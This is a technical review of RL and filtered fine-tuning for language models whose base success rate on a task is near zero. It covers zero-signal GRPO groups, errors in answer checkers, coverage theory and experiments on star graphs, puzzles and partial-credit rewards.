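*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses recorded results for 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 64 times and never solved 4.0% of them, or about 8,600. Bay and Yearick treat the success rate p on these problems as 0 and conclude that no amount of extra sampling would help. But 64 failed attempts don't establish that p is 0, and many of these problems could have success rates of 0.1% or 1%. In tests by Tong and colleagues, DeepSeekMath models eventually produced correct final answers to more than 99% of 500 MATH questions.

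Pooling failures across questions gives a much tighter limit on the average success rate. If a model fails 64 times on each of 1,000 questions, the 64,000 failures put the average below about 0.005%. But this doesn't work if someone chose the questions because the model had failed them, as with the hard set in *Cog-DRIFT*. Some questions get into such a set through bad luck, so estimating its average requires fresh samples.

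### Groups that fail entirely

Like rejection sampling, GRPO gets no signal from a question when all G sampled answers are wrong. GRPO also gets none when all G are correct, so if each answer is correct with probability p, the chance of no signal is (1 − p)ᴳ + pᴳ. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, all eight answers are wrong 92% of the time, and the chance that all eight are correct is negligible.

In the example with 1,000 questions, GRPO with groups of eight would get a training signal from about 149 questions at p = 0.02 and from only four at p = 0.0005. The 20 questions with p = 1 yield 640 examples for fine-tuning but no signal for GRPO, because every answer in each group is correct.

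*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the success rate below which most groups of sampled answers give no training signal, which is about 8.3% for groups of eight. At the worst point of training in that paper, 85% of groups gave no signal.

One success is enough to make a group useful. Bay and Yearick prove that for a group with c correct samples, GRPO's update is

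√(c(G − c)) / G × (average gradient of correct samples − average gradient of incorrect samples),

where a sample's gradient is its ∇ log P. With one success in eight, the first factor is 0.33, compared with a maximum of 0.5 when half the samples succeed. The main problem at low success rates is therefore the groups with no success at all.

Larger groups help, but they need to be very large. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, calculate that the average number of samples needed to see both a success and a failure is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1. At a success rate of p = 0.01, this is about 100, and a 90% chance of seeing both takes 229 samples. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with groups of eight, the share of groups in which every sample failed peaked near 95% early in training and was still around 20% late in training. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that increasing the group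 size from 8 to 64 would reduce the share of groups without a signal, where all samples fail or all succeed, from 44% to 17%.

RL returns to the same questions as the model improves, so a question that fails at first can succeed later. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many questions never produced a correct sample during training:

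| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.9% | 29.8% | 21.8% |
| During GRPO training | 40.2% | 10.3% | 1.3% |

GRPO almost eliminated unsolved questions for the strongest model, Qwen3, but two-fifths remained for Llama. These figures depend on the amount of sampling as well as on the model. The main runs had 500 steps of 128 questions from a set of 15,000, so each question came up only about four times, usually with eight samples. Some of the unsolved questions may just have needed more attempts. (Liao and colleagues go on to propose hints as a remedy.)

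*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training. The model's relative performance tended to be lower when the share of questions whose samples all failed was higher, with a correlation of −0.86. This fits the argument above, but a better model has fewer such questions anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that these questions held training back.

### Why a measured success rate can be too low

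A model may score near zero because it can't solve the questions, or because something prevents the checker from finding or accepting its answers. The measured success rate has two parts:

measured rate = share of outputs with an answer the checker can find × share of those answers it accepts.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports separately how often the grader could find a usable answer and how often it accepted that answer. For a small Gemma 3 model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the grader found a usable answer in 92.9% of outputs and accepted 38.6% of those, for an overall accuracy of 35.9%. Unreadable answers made little difference to the score. If the grader had found a usable answer in only 5% of outputs, the overall accuracy would have been a very poor measure of the model's ability.

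A length limit stops generation when an output reaches a set number of tokens, often before the model has given an answer. The first check is how many outputs hit this limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested several limits with the same model and task. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of outputs were cut off and accuracy was 51.55%. At 512 tokens, only 3.0% were cut off and accuracy was 92.04%. Doubling the limit again, to 1,024 tokens, raised accuracy by only 1.14 percentage points.

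Raising the token limit and sampling again is a more reliable way to measure the limit's effect than comparing finished and unfinished outputs at a single limit. With a 512-token limit on GSM8K, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found 99.0% accuracy for finished outputs and 31.8% for unfinished ones. But harder questions tend to need longer answers, so the limit may account for only part of this gap.

The script that extracts final answers can mark a correct answer wrong because it looks in the wrong place. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B ends its output with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s". A script that looks only inside a LaTeX box (a command that draws a frame) marks this output wrong. A version of the same model trained with RL puts its B in a box, and the script marks it correct.

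On 500 questions from the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, RL raised the score by 30.6 points under the box-only script, but by 9.8 points when a script also found answers in the ordinary text of the same outputs. Across four pairs of models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain to format. The effect of format was close to zero on free-form mathematics problems, where both the original and the RL-trained models put nearly all their answers in boxes.

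This kind of error is easy to find by running a second extraction script on the saved outputs. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to RL failures, lists the extraction script among the first things to check when the reward is zero.

Even when the script finds the answer, the checker can reject a correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors, reports that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. It also cites an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. In *TinyV* (2025), two language models re-examined rejected answers to Big-Math questions. Correct answers had most often been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Llama may therefore have correctly answered some of the Big-Math problems it "never solved".

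If a checker randomly rejects half of all correct answers, it halves the dataset. A wrong answer key can be worse for an individual question, because the measured success rate may stay at zero no matter how many correct samples the model produces. If nearly all the samples give the same answer and the checker rejects it, someone should check the key by hand.

A poor prompt can lower the success rate. It may not make the task clear, or the model may answer and then keep writing. In Lyu's tests, nearly all the outputs from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model ran to the token limit. Raising the limit may not help if the model doesn't stop on its own. Developers can test for a prompt problem by sampling the same questions with several prompts, including one with solved examples. If one prompt works much better, the model has at least some of the necessary skill. Each prompt needs enough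 samples, because prompts with success rates of 0.1% and 1% can both easily produce no correct answers in 64 attempts.

**Missing skill.** This is the likely explanation if outputs finish, the checker can find the answers, different prompts give similarly low rates, and a person who reads the rejected answers agrees that they are wrong. It then helps to find out which skill is missing. Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026), in *Selective Left-Shift*, sorted the errors that Qwen3-8B made when writing programs in Julia, a language that is uncommon in training data:

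| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax or compilation error | 45.9% | 0.6% |
| Error while running | 7.5% | 13.8% |
| Wrong output | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| Correct | 44.0% | 57.9% |

The fine-tuning data consisted of fewer than 1,000 checked programs written by stronger models. Before fine-tuning, syntax errors hid the model's other mistakes, because a program that doesn't compile can't give a wrong result. Only 2.5% of its programs ran and gave a wrong result, which made Julia's syntax seem like the main problem. Fine-tuning removed almost all the syntax errors, but the share of correct programs rose by only 13.9 percentage points.

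The model did much worse in Ballerina, a language it had hardly seen. It solved 4.4% of the problems before fine-tuning and 56.0% after similar training on Ballerina programs. It probably did badly at first largely because it didn't know the language, since fewer than 1,000 examples are unlikely to have taught it general programming from scratch.

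## What theory says about a base model that rarely succeeds

The success rate determines how many correct outputs a developer can expect from a given number of samples. Theorists have found that the number of samples any method would need to produce a reliably better model depends mostly on coverage, meaning how much probability the base model places on good outputs.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study a model that trains on its own outputs without outside feedback. Such training often improves performance, even though it can't create information that the model lacks. Their explanation is that models are often better at recognizing good responses than at producing them. Training can make those responses easier to produce, which they call sharpening.

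To turn this into mathematics, they need a measure of quality that comes from the model itself. They use log P(s | x), the log-probability that the base model gives to a whole response s to question x. The best response is then the most likely one:

s*(x) = the response s with the highest P(s | x).

Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely response. Suppose a response starts with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each full response has probability 0.30. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that full response has probability 0.36. The most likely response starts with B, but choosing one token at a time leads to A. Huang and colleagues show that finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, even though computing the probability of a given response is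 easy.

A sharpened model gives the best response, s*(x), a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a small share ε of questions. In practice, a probability above one half is enough. Each token of the best response then has a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so choosing the most likely token at each step produces the whole response.

The simplest sharpening method, SFT on best-of-N outputs, closely resembles rejection sampling fine-tuning. It draws N responses to each of n questions, keeps the most likely response to each, and fine-tunes the model on those n responses. Because it selects responses by likelihood instead of using a checker, every question yields a training example, whether or not the response is correct.

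### The coverage coefficient

Huang and colleagues analyze methods in what they call the sample-and-evaluate framework. A method in this framework can draw questions, sample responses from the base model and obtain the probability of each sampled response, but it has no access to the model's internals. They measure a method's efficiency by the total number of responses it samples, m = n × N, where n is the number of questions and N is the number of responses per question.

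This cost depends on the coverage coefficient:

C = average over questions of 1 / P(s*(x) | x).

This is the average wait for the best response, averaged over all questions.

A few very hard questions can dominate this average. Suppose the best response has a probability of 0.5 on 99% of questions and one in a million on the other 1%. Then

C = 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,002.

Without the hard questions, C would be 2. The hard questions lower the average probability of the best response only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.495.

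### How many samples sharpening needs

Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cost of every method in this framework. For any C and any error rate ε, they construct a set Π of possible base models whose coverage coefficients are at most about C. A method that doesn't know which of these models it has, and must sharpen any of them on all but a share ε of questions, needs at least

m ≳ C × log|Π| / (ε² × (1 + log(C/ε)))

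samples, where ≳ leaves out a constant factor and log is the natural logarithm. The term log|Π| reflects how many possibilities the method has to tell apart. Doubling C nearly doubles the required number of samples, and halving ε nearly quadruples it.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes how to build a hard case for a similar bound. Most of the questions a method draws are the same one, on which all the candidate models behave alike. The models differ only on rare questions, so the method must draw many questions to find an informative one, and then take many samples on it to tell the models apart.

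SFT on best-of-N outputs nearly matches the lower bound. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, it succeeds with a number of samples on the order of

C × log(|Π|/ρ) × log(1/δ) / (δε²).

The factor of ε² comes from two separate requirements:

- **Enough samples per question.** Since the average wait is C, at most a share ε of questions can have a wait longer than C/ε. On the rest, (C/ε) × log(2/δ) samples miss the best response with probability at most δ/2.
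- **Enough questions.** For the fine-tuned model to do well on new questions, n has to be on the order of log|Π| / (δε).

These worst-case figures can be far too pessimistic. In the example with C ≈ 10,002, if the developer accepts failure on 2% of questions, C/ε is about 500,000 samples per question. But the hard questions make up only 1% of the total, so the developer could ignore them. On the others, five samples include the best response 97% of the time.

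Drawing the same number of samples for every question is also wasteful. Huang and colleagues analyse a version that stops once the most likely response so far has a probability of at least log(2/δ)/k, where k is the number of samples drawn. With δ = 0.1, it stops after about 6 samples when the best response has a probability of 0.5, and after about 3 million when the probability is one in a million. In the example, it draws about 30,000 samples per question on average, whereas a fixed number large enough for the hard questions would be 3 million. Adaptive sampling reduces the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε. The number of samples still grows in proportion to coverage, and a second lower bound shows that adaptive methods can't generally avoid this.

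A developer with an answer key can adapt more simply by sampling answers to each question until enough are correct. Tong and colleagues did this with a target of 40.

### What carries over to an answer key

The sharpening theorems don't apply directly to rejection sampling fine-tuning, because the most likely response may be wrong. Huang and colleagues describe methods that use outside feedback, including STaR, as "not directly comparable" with theirs.

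The argument about waiting still applies, with the success rate p in place of the probability of the best response. But the lower bound doesn't necessarily hold, because an answer key contains information that the base model may not have.

The coverage coefficient can also be much larger than the average of 1/p, because it uses the probability of one exact text, while p includes every correct solution in any wording. If the tokens of a 200-token solution have a typical probability of 0.95, the exact text has a probability of about 0.0035%. The model could still answer the question correctly 90% of the time by writing many different correct solutions. Huang and colleagues partly address this by also counting responses that are nearly as likely as the best one, which lowers the coefficient.

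Likelihood is also a less reliable sign of a good response when the model is weak. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, choosing the most likely of up to 50 responses beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but in some cases drawing more responses lowered accuracy. They attribute this partly to base models that performed poorly, such as Llama 3.2 3B on some tasks, and partly to likelihood favouring short answers with too little reasoning. The theory assumes that the most likely response is a good one, which is least plausible for a model that rarely succeeds.

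*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training with a real checker. It defines a relative budget, which is the limit on response length divided by the average number of tokens the base model needs to reach a correct solution. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and an average of 10,000, the relative budget is 0.1. As it approaches zero, correct solutions within the limit become rare and the paper's bound on the number of samples for RL goes to infinity. In the paper's experiments, learning was most efficient at a relative budget of 1.5 to 2. The theory leaves out questions for which the average number of tokens needed is infinite, including those the base model never solves.

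*RL-STaR* (2024) gives conditions under which STaR improves a model. In a simplified setting where each reasoning step depends only on the previous one, the base model must beat random guessing at every step except at most one, where it must still match random guessing. If these conditions hold, the model improves in every round and eventually approaches the best possible reasoner.

A model can meet this condition and still be hard to improve, because it rarely produces a fully correct chain. For example, a model that does only slightly better than chance on ten steps with four options each will get all ten right about once in a million attempts, so finding one correct chain takes about a million samples.

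Training can also reinforce wrong steps instead of right ones if the base model starts out poor. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a simple case in which RL succeeds if the base model chooses the right sub-task often enough, and provably gets stuck if it doesn't. In this case, wrong steps sometimes lead to a correct answer, which training rewards.

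### How pre-training produces coverage

The sharpening theorems take the base model's coverage as given. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask where it comes from. Their measure compares the trained model P with the distribution D that produced its training data. For a question x and response s drawn from the data, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = probability that D(s | x) / P(s | x) ≥ N.

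This is the share of the data's responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better.

Making very hard questions even harder raises the coverage coefficient but not the profile. In the earlier example, if the data always gives the best response, the model gives it with probability one in a million on 1% of questions and one half on the rest. At N = 100, the profile is therefore 1%. It would stay at 1% if the hard questions were even harder, because a hundred samples would almost never include the best response anyway.

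Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed when a checker scores responses 0 or 1. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) restates this guarantee with explicit numbers. If the coverage profile Cov_N is at most one half, then 2N × log(1/ε) samples give a success rate within Cov_N + ε of the data's success rate. For example, with N = 100, Cov_N = 1% and ε = 0.01, about 921 samples give a success rate within two percentage points of the data's.

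Pre-training doesn't minimize this profile directly. It minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log P over the training data. Cross-entropy equals a fixed amount that depends only on the data, plus the KL divergence, which is the average of log(D/P). An average can hide what happens in the tail. Consider two invented models, and suppose the data's responses are always correct:

| | Model A | Model B |
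|---|---|---|
| Error | Every correct response is 20 times too rare | Perfect on 90% of questions, but correct responses are a million times too rare on the other 10% |
| KL divergence | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Cov_100 | 0% | 10% |
| Success with 1 sample | 5% | 90% |
| Success with 100 samples | 99% | 90% |

Model B has better cross-entropy and is far more accurate with one sample, but model A is better with a hundred samples and would supply correct solutions for fine-tuning to almost every question.

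Cross-entropy also depends on length. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e),

where KL is the divergence for the whole response, summed over its tokens. If the model loses just 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens, KL is 10. Guaranteeing a profile of 10% from this formula would then take an N of more than 10⁴³. If the formula described real models accurately, repeated sampling would be hopeless for long solutions.

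Chen and colleagues prove that a model trained to maximize the likelihood of its data can have good coverage even when its cross-entropy is poor. In a simple class of token-by-token models, the KL divergence can grow in proportion to response length, but their bound on the coverage profile barely depends on length.

If a model gives a training response 1/N of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that response is log N lower than the true distribution's. A model that did this on many responses would fit the training data worse than the true distribution does, so maximizing likelihood would rule it out. But small errors spread over many tokens can add up to a large KL divergence without making many responses extremely rare.

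This argument gives a stronger guarantee for common responses than for rare ones. If an answer makes up 0.1% of the data, there is a 61% chance that a training set of 500 examples doesn't contain it. When it is missing, a model that simply matches the observed frequencies gives it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model fails to cover only 0.1% of the data. The model's overall coverage is still good, but it is useless if that rare answer is the only correct one.

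Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the data contains good responses to the task reasonably often. If 10% of the data's responses are correct and Cov_{N/10} is ε, the error of best-of-N sampling is at most about 10ε. This guarantee weakens as correct responses become rarer in the data. The main theorem also assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly and that pre-training and later training use the same kinds of questions. Chen and colleagues leave open the minimal requirements for RL.

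Fine-tuning before RL can affect coverage too. Malladi and colleagues changed SFT to skip the responses whose loss had already fallen most. On one set of Python problems, their version lowered OLMo 3 7B's pass@1 from 53.0% to 51.4% but raised its pass@16 from 74.7% to 78.8%.

### Whether exploration can replace coverage

The approaches so far wait for good responses to turn up, but under stronger assumptions a method can search for them. Huang and colleagues analyse an RL method called XPO, which adds a bonus for exploring responses unlike those it has already tried. The number of samples XPO needs doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient.

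The method works when responses share structure. In the main example, a response's probability depends on a list of d known features, and the model is a set of d weights on those features. Learning the weights from some responses also reveals the quality of others that the method has never sampled. The number of samples needed then grows only polynomially with d, whereas SFT on best-of-N outputs can need exponentially many. The result also requires the best response to be more likely than every other response by a fixed margin.

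Needing few samples isn't the same as running quickly, however. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the number of responses that receive a score from the number of times a method samples from a model. They assume an outside source of rewards, such as a person or a proof checker, and a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. Their version of the coverage coefficient is

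C = the largest value of P*(s | x) / P(s | x) over all questions and responses,

where P* is the best possible model under that penalty.

For the same feature-based models, XPO needs a number of scores that grows with d² and doesn't depend on C. But nobody knows how to carry out its training step efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that coverage limits the amount of sampling even when it doesn't limit the number of scores. If d is large enough, any method in their framework must either score at least an eighth of all possible responses or sample at least on the order of

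min(C, e^(1/(2β)))

times.

The proof uses one question with a single high-reward response, to which the base model gives very little probability. A method can keep sampling from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C attempts. It can also try different settings of the model's weights until one makes the response likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with d. Using feedback more cleverly doesn't help until the response has appeared.

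The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of scores low while sampling about as efficiently as the lower bound allows. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests scores only when a pair's features differ enough from those of the pairs already scored. It then fits a reward model to the scores and uses rejection sampling to draw better responses. The amount of sampling grows in proportion to C, but the number of scores doesn't depend on it.

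This saves a lot of work when responses are hard to score. In rejection sampling fine-tuning with an answer key, scoring takes almost no work and most of the compute goes to generating responses, so SpannerSampling would save little. The lower bound applies to the number of responses generated.

Exploring partial responses is one way around that bound. Suppose the best model makes each token of a good response at most twice as likely as the base model does. Over 30 tokens, the whole response could still be 2³⁰, or about a billion, times more likely. A method that can return to a promising beginning and try different next tokens doesn't have to produce the whole response by luck. Foster and colleagues prove that the computation such a method needs depends on the largest ratio for a single token, here 2, instead of the ratio for the whole response. They assume that the best model has the same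 simple feature-based form at every token, and they present the algorithm as a proof of concept.

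## Experiments that start from no or almost no correct answers

Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR failed on addition when they used GPT-2, an older and smaller model than GPT-J. Their explanation is that the first round works only if the model already does better than chance when its prompt includes solved examples.

GPT-J learned the same task even though it started out getting less than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. A random guess at the sum of two two-digit numbers is right about 0.6% of the time, so GPT-J did little or no better than chance on these. But the questions were split equally among numbers of one to five digits, and the one-digit sums evidently gave it correct solutions to train on. Without hints, one-digit sums made up so much of the early training data that the model overfit them when training started with 300 steps instead of the usual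 40.

GPT-J wrote its working in a fixed format, with one line for each pair of digits and a note of what to carry. Adding numbers with one more digit takes one more line of the same kind, which probably explains why GPT-J, without hints, learned to add numbers of each length only after it had learned the length before.

### Star graphs

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, looked for a task on which the base model had no easy questions to start from. They used star graphs, which have a centre node with several branches. The prompt lists the connections and names the centre and the end of one branch. The model has to output the nodes on the path between them, for example 4, 2, 7. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each.

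The task needs no outside knowledge. A model can solve it by following a branch to its end and going back to try another if it was wrong. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it without error would be right one time in ten. The base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced no correct paths, so it probably couldn't follow long branches reliably.

Prakash and Buvanesh trained it on the hard graphs with four RL methods:

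- **Dr. GRPO** is a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It drew five samples per question.
- **VinePPO** gives each reasoning step its own score, based on how much the step improves the chance of success.
- **Progress Rewards** also scores steps, but a second model, the prover, estimates the chance of success.
- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** rewards the model for getting at least one of N samples right, which should encourage variety.

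All four methods stayed at zero, even though the two that score steps trained for about five times as long as the others. On graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the base model started at about 20%, all four learned the task, so a programming error probably didn't cause the failures.

The step scores should have helped, because they are meant to give feedback even on unfinished solutions. VinePPO's score for step i is

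V(steps 1 to i) − V(steps 1 to i − 1),

where V is the share of attempts that succeed when the model continues from that point. Prakash and Buvanesh used three attempts per point. If none of them succeeds before or after the step, the score is 0 − 0 = 0, however good the step was. The method can only divide up credit for successes that the model already produces.

Progress Rewards can avoid this by using a stronger prover. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two. With a prover that solved about 65% of the hard graphs, about 50% of the step scores were non-zero, and with one that solved about 85%, about 60% were. The model still learned nothing, and its outputs often turned into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained. A step that helps a strong prover may be useless to a model that can't finish the solution.

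Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed for another reason. It lowers the probability of wrong outputs, and these reductions become very large when nearly every output is wrong. They also made the model's output repetitive. The method failed even on graphs with five branches of five nodes, which Dr. GRPO could learn.

### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then left Dr. GRPO unchanged and added easier graphs to the training set, in equal proportion to the hard ones.

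| Easier graphs added | Behaviour on the hard graphs | Hard graphs learned? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Finds the right branch | Yes, about 85% correct |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | Often tries only two branches, then answers | No |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | Shows no sign of going back after a wrong branch | No |
| All three kinds | Finds the right branch | Yes |

In the two failed runs, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the questions and none of the hard half. When a graph's branches have two nodes, the model can look up the answer in the list of connections without searching. When a graph has only two branches, the model can earn reward through a habit that fails on graphs with ten.

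The weaker of the two provers had trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes. It still scored 65% on the hard graphs, so most of the skill transferred without any hard training questions. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty level, because it is hard to predict which one will help. Their evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task, and the approach still needs easy questions that the model sometimes gets right.

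### Raising and lowering the starting probability

The star-graph experiments vary the success rate by changing the task. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model and kept the same task, which was to output a version of the film quote "life is like a box of chocolates".

They made two altered copies of each base model. They made the target quote more likely in the first copy by using SFT on a mixture of 20% target quote and 80% other film lines, and less likely in the second by training in the opposite direction. RL then gave a reward of 0 for outputs without the quote and 0.5 to 1 for outputs with it, depending on how much extra text there was. The table shows how often each model produced the quote in 10,000 samples before and after RL.

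| Model | Probability raised | Unaltered | Probability lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

The starting probability of a correct answer mattered more than model size. The largest model learned nothing when it started at zero, while the smallest rose from 8% to 92.5%. Zero here means no correct answers in 10,000 samples, which puts the true probability below about 0.03%.

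The unaltered Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.52%, improved little for about 40 training steps and then improved quickly. Clay and colleagues say that Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 0.48%, "failed entirely", but they measured a twentyfold rise to 10.0%. That result supports only the weaker claim that the model did not master the task in the time available. The models with lowered probabilities are also imperfect evidence, because training a model to avoid a text can damage it in other ways.

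Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit for text similar to the quote. The reward was 1 − D/n, where D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the quote and n is the length of the longer of the two. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. The unaltered Qwen3-8B and the models with lowered probabilities stayed at zero.

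Partial credit made a larger difference on a competition mathematics problem. The task is to count the integer pairs (x, y) between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.92%, or 5 correct answers in 128. RL with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10.2%, and RL with partial credit raised it to 92.2%.

The partial credit came from a 32-billion-parameter model that checked each solution for five milestones. Clay and colleagues wrote the milestones for this one problem, with rewards rising from 0.05 for the first to 0.25 for the last. An answer of 118, which results from counting the pair (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. Writing such a reward requires knowing how to solve the problem, so much of the information came from outside the model being trained.

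The copy that Clay and colleagues had trained away from the correct answer never produced it, even when the reward included partial credit. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a solution could earn without the correct answer, so it had apparently learned almost everything except the last step.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a good enough reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never shows. Their results support this for starting rates between about 0.3% and 4%. None of their models learned the behaviour when its measured starting rate was zero.

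### Partial credit from unit tests

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got a model to learn even though its measured rate of correct answers started at zero. They took Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and translated it into a programming language that no model had seen. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program has to accept every tape that contains a certain colour sequence.

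Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%. Training it using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve it. When the reward was the share of unit tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but it still wrote almost no fully correct programs.

Sun and colleagues then continued from a checkpoint of this second run but switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, less than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Each step used 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 programs in total. Even a success rate of 0.1%, which would look like zero on a plot, would have produced about three correct programs every four steps, and that can be enough to learn from.

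The same procedure failed on PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles. The share of tests passed rose a little, but the model never wrote a fully correct program.

Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model went on to master HAS after training on the family that involved matching colour patterns, but made little progress on HAS after the family that involved reading the tape as a binary number. This agrees with the star-graph result that the easier questions have to exercise a skill the hard ones need.

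### Encouraging exploration on hard mathematics

Developers often try to solve the lack of correct answers by making the model's attempts more varied. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. The model could use up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, so a short length limit can't explain the failures.

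**Entropy bonus.** Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a bonus for high entropy rewards the model for being less predictable. With this bonus, the share of problems with at least one correct solution out of eight stayed close to that of ordinary RL. Entropy rose out of control early in training, and the model never recovered.

Raising GRPO's clipping limit also increased entropy without making more problems solvable. The limit caps the credit a token gets for becoming more probable in one update, so raising it should let the model learn more from its rare correct solutions.

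**Training for pass@k.** Here the model earns a reward if any of k samples is correct. Performance fell as k increased. The gradient of pass@k shows why this can't help at zero:

∇[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p.

For small p, this is about k times the ordinary gradient. It magnifies the signal from a correct sample, but still provides no signal when a batch has no correct samples.

These problems were less hopeless than 128 failures suggest. On fresh samples, the base model's average success rate was 0.57%, and its pass@16 was 7.4%. Ordinary RL on the hard problems raised these figures to 13.6% and 32.9%. The experiments therefore show that the three changes added little to ordinary RL, and they don't show that RL was helpless. (The method that Qu and colleagues propose gives the model the opening of a human solution.)

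Adding easier problems lowered the success rate on the hard ones, the opposite of its effect in the star-graph experiment. With 256 hard problems alone, the success rate on them reached 13.6%. Adding 256 easier problems reduced it to 8.2%, and adding about 1,000 reduced it to 2.2%. Over the same three runs, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition rose from 49.6% to 57.2% and then 61.9%. The model improved on problems within its reach instead of learning the hard ones.

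Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference. Problems that already produce rewards dominate the updates, which can hold back progress on the others. They tested the idea by pairing a hard problem with one easy problem at a time. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated one slowed it down a lot, even though the two easy problems had similar success rates.

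Differences between the tasks help to reconcile the two findings. The same search procedure solves every star graph, whereas two competition problems may have no useful idea in common. Ordinary RL had also made no progress on the hard graphs, so there was none to lose, while performance on the hard mathematics problems was already improving without help.

### From reinforcement learning to filtered fine-tuning

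Most of these experiments used RL, but their main result also applies to SFT on filtered outputs, which likewise gets no signal when every sample fails. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports results for both methods on a model trained on programming tasks of depth 1 but none of depth 2, the next level of composition. Rejection sampling with 512 samples for each of 500 depth-2 tasks produced no correct programs in 256,000 attempts, so there would have been nothing to fine-tune on. With GRPO, an RL method, pass@64 on depth-2 tasks never exceeded 1% in any of four configurations.

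The instabilities mostly don't carry over to filtered SFT, which ignores wrong outputs and has no entropy bonus. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning broke down because it pushed wrong outputs away too strongly.

Sudden improvement after a long plateau depends on RL's constant resampling, which lets each success make the next one more likely. In the HAS experiment, the plateau after the switch to pass-or-fail rewards lasted for roughly 346,000 programs (about 450 × 768). A developer who samples one batch from the base model and trains once gets none of this benefit. Running several rounds recovers part of it.

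Sun and colleagues also tried a method between the two, which stored correct programs and reused them when the same puzzle came up again. The sudden improvement came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final success rate.

Partial credit is harder to use with SFT. A developer could keep the programs that pass the most unit tests, but until one passes them all, the training set would contain only wrong programs, and SFT would reinforce their mistakes along with the parts that work.

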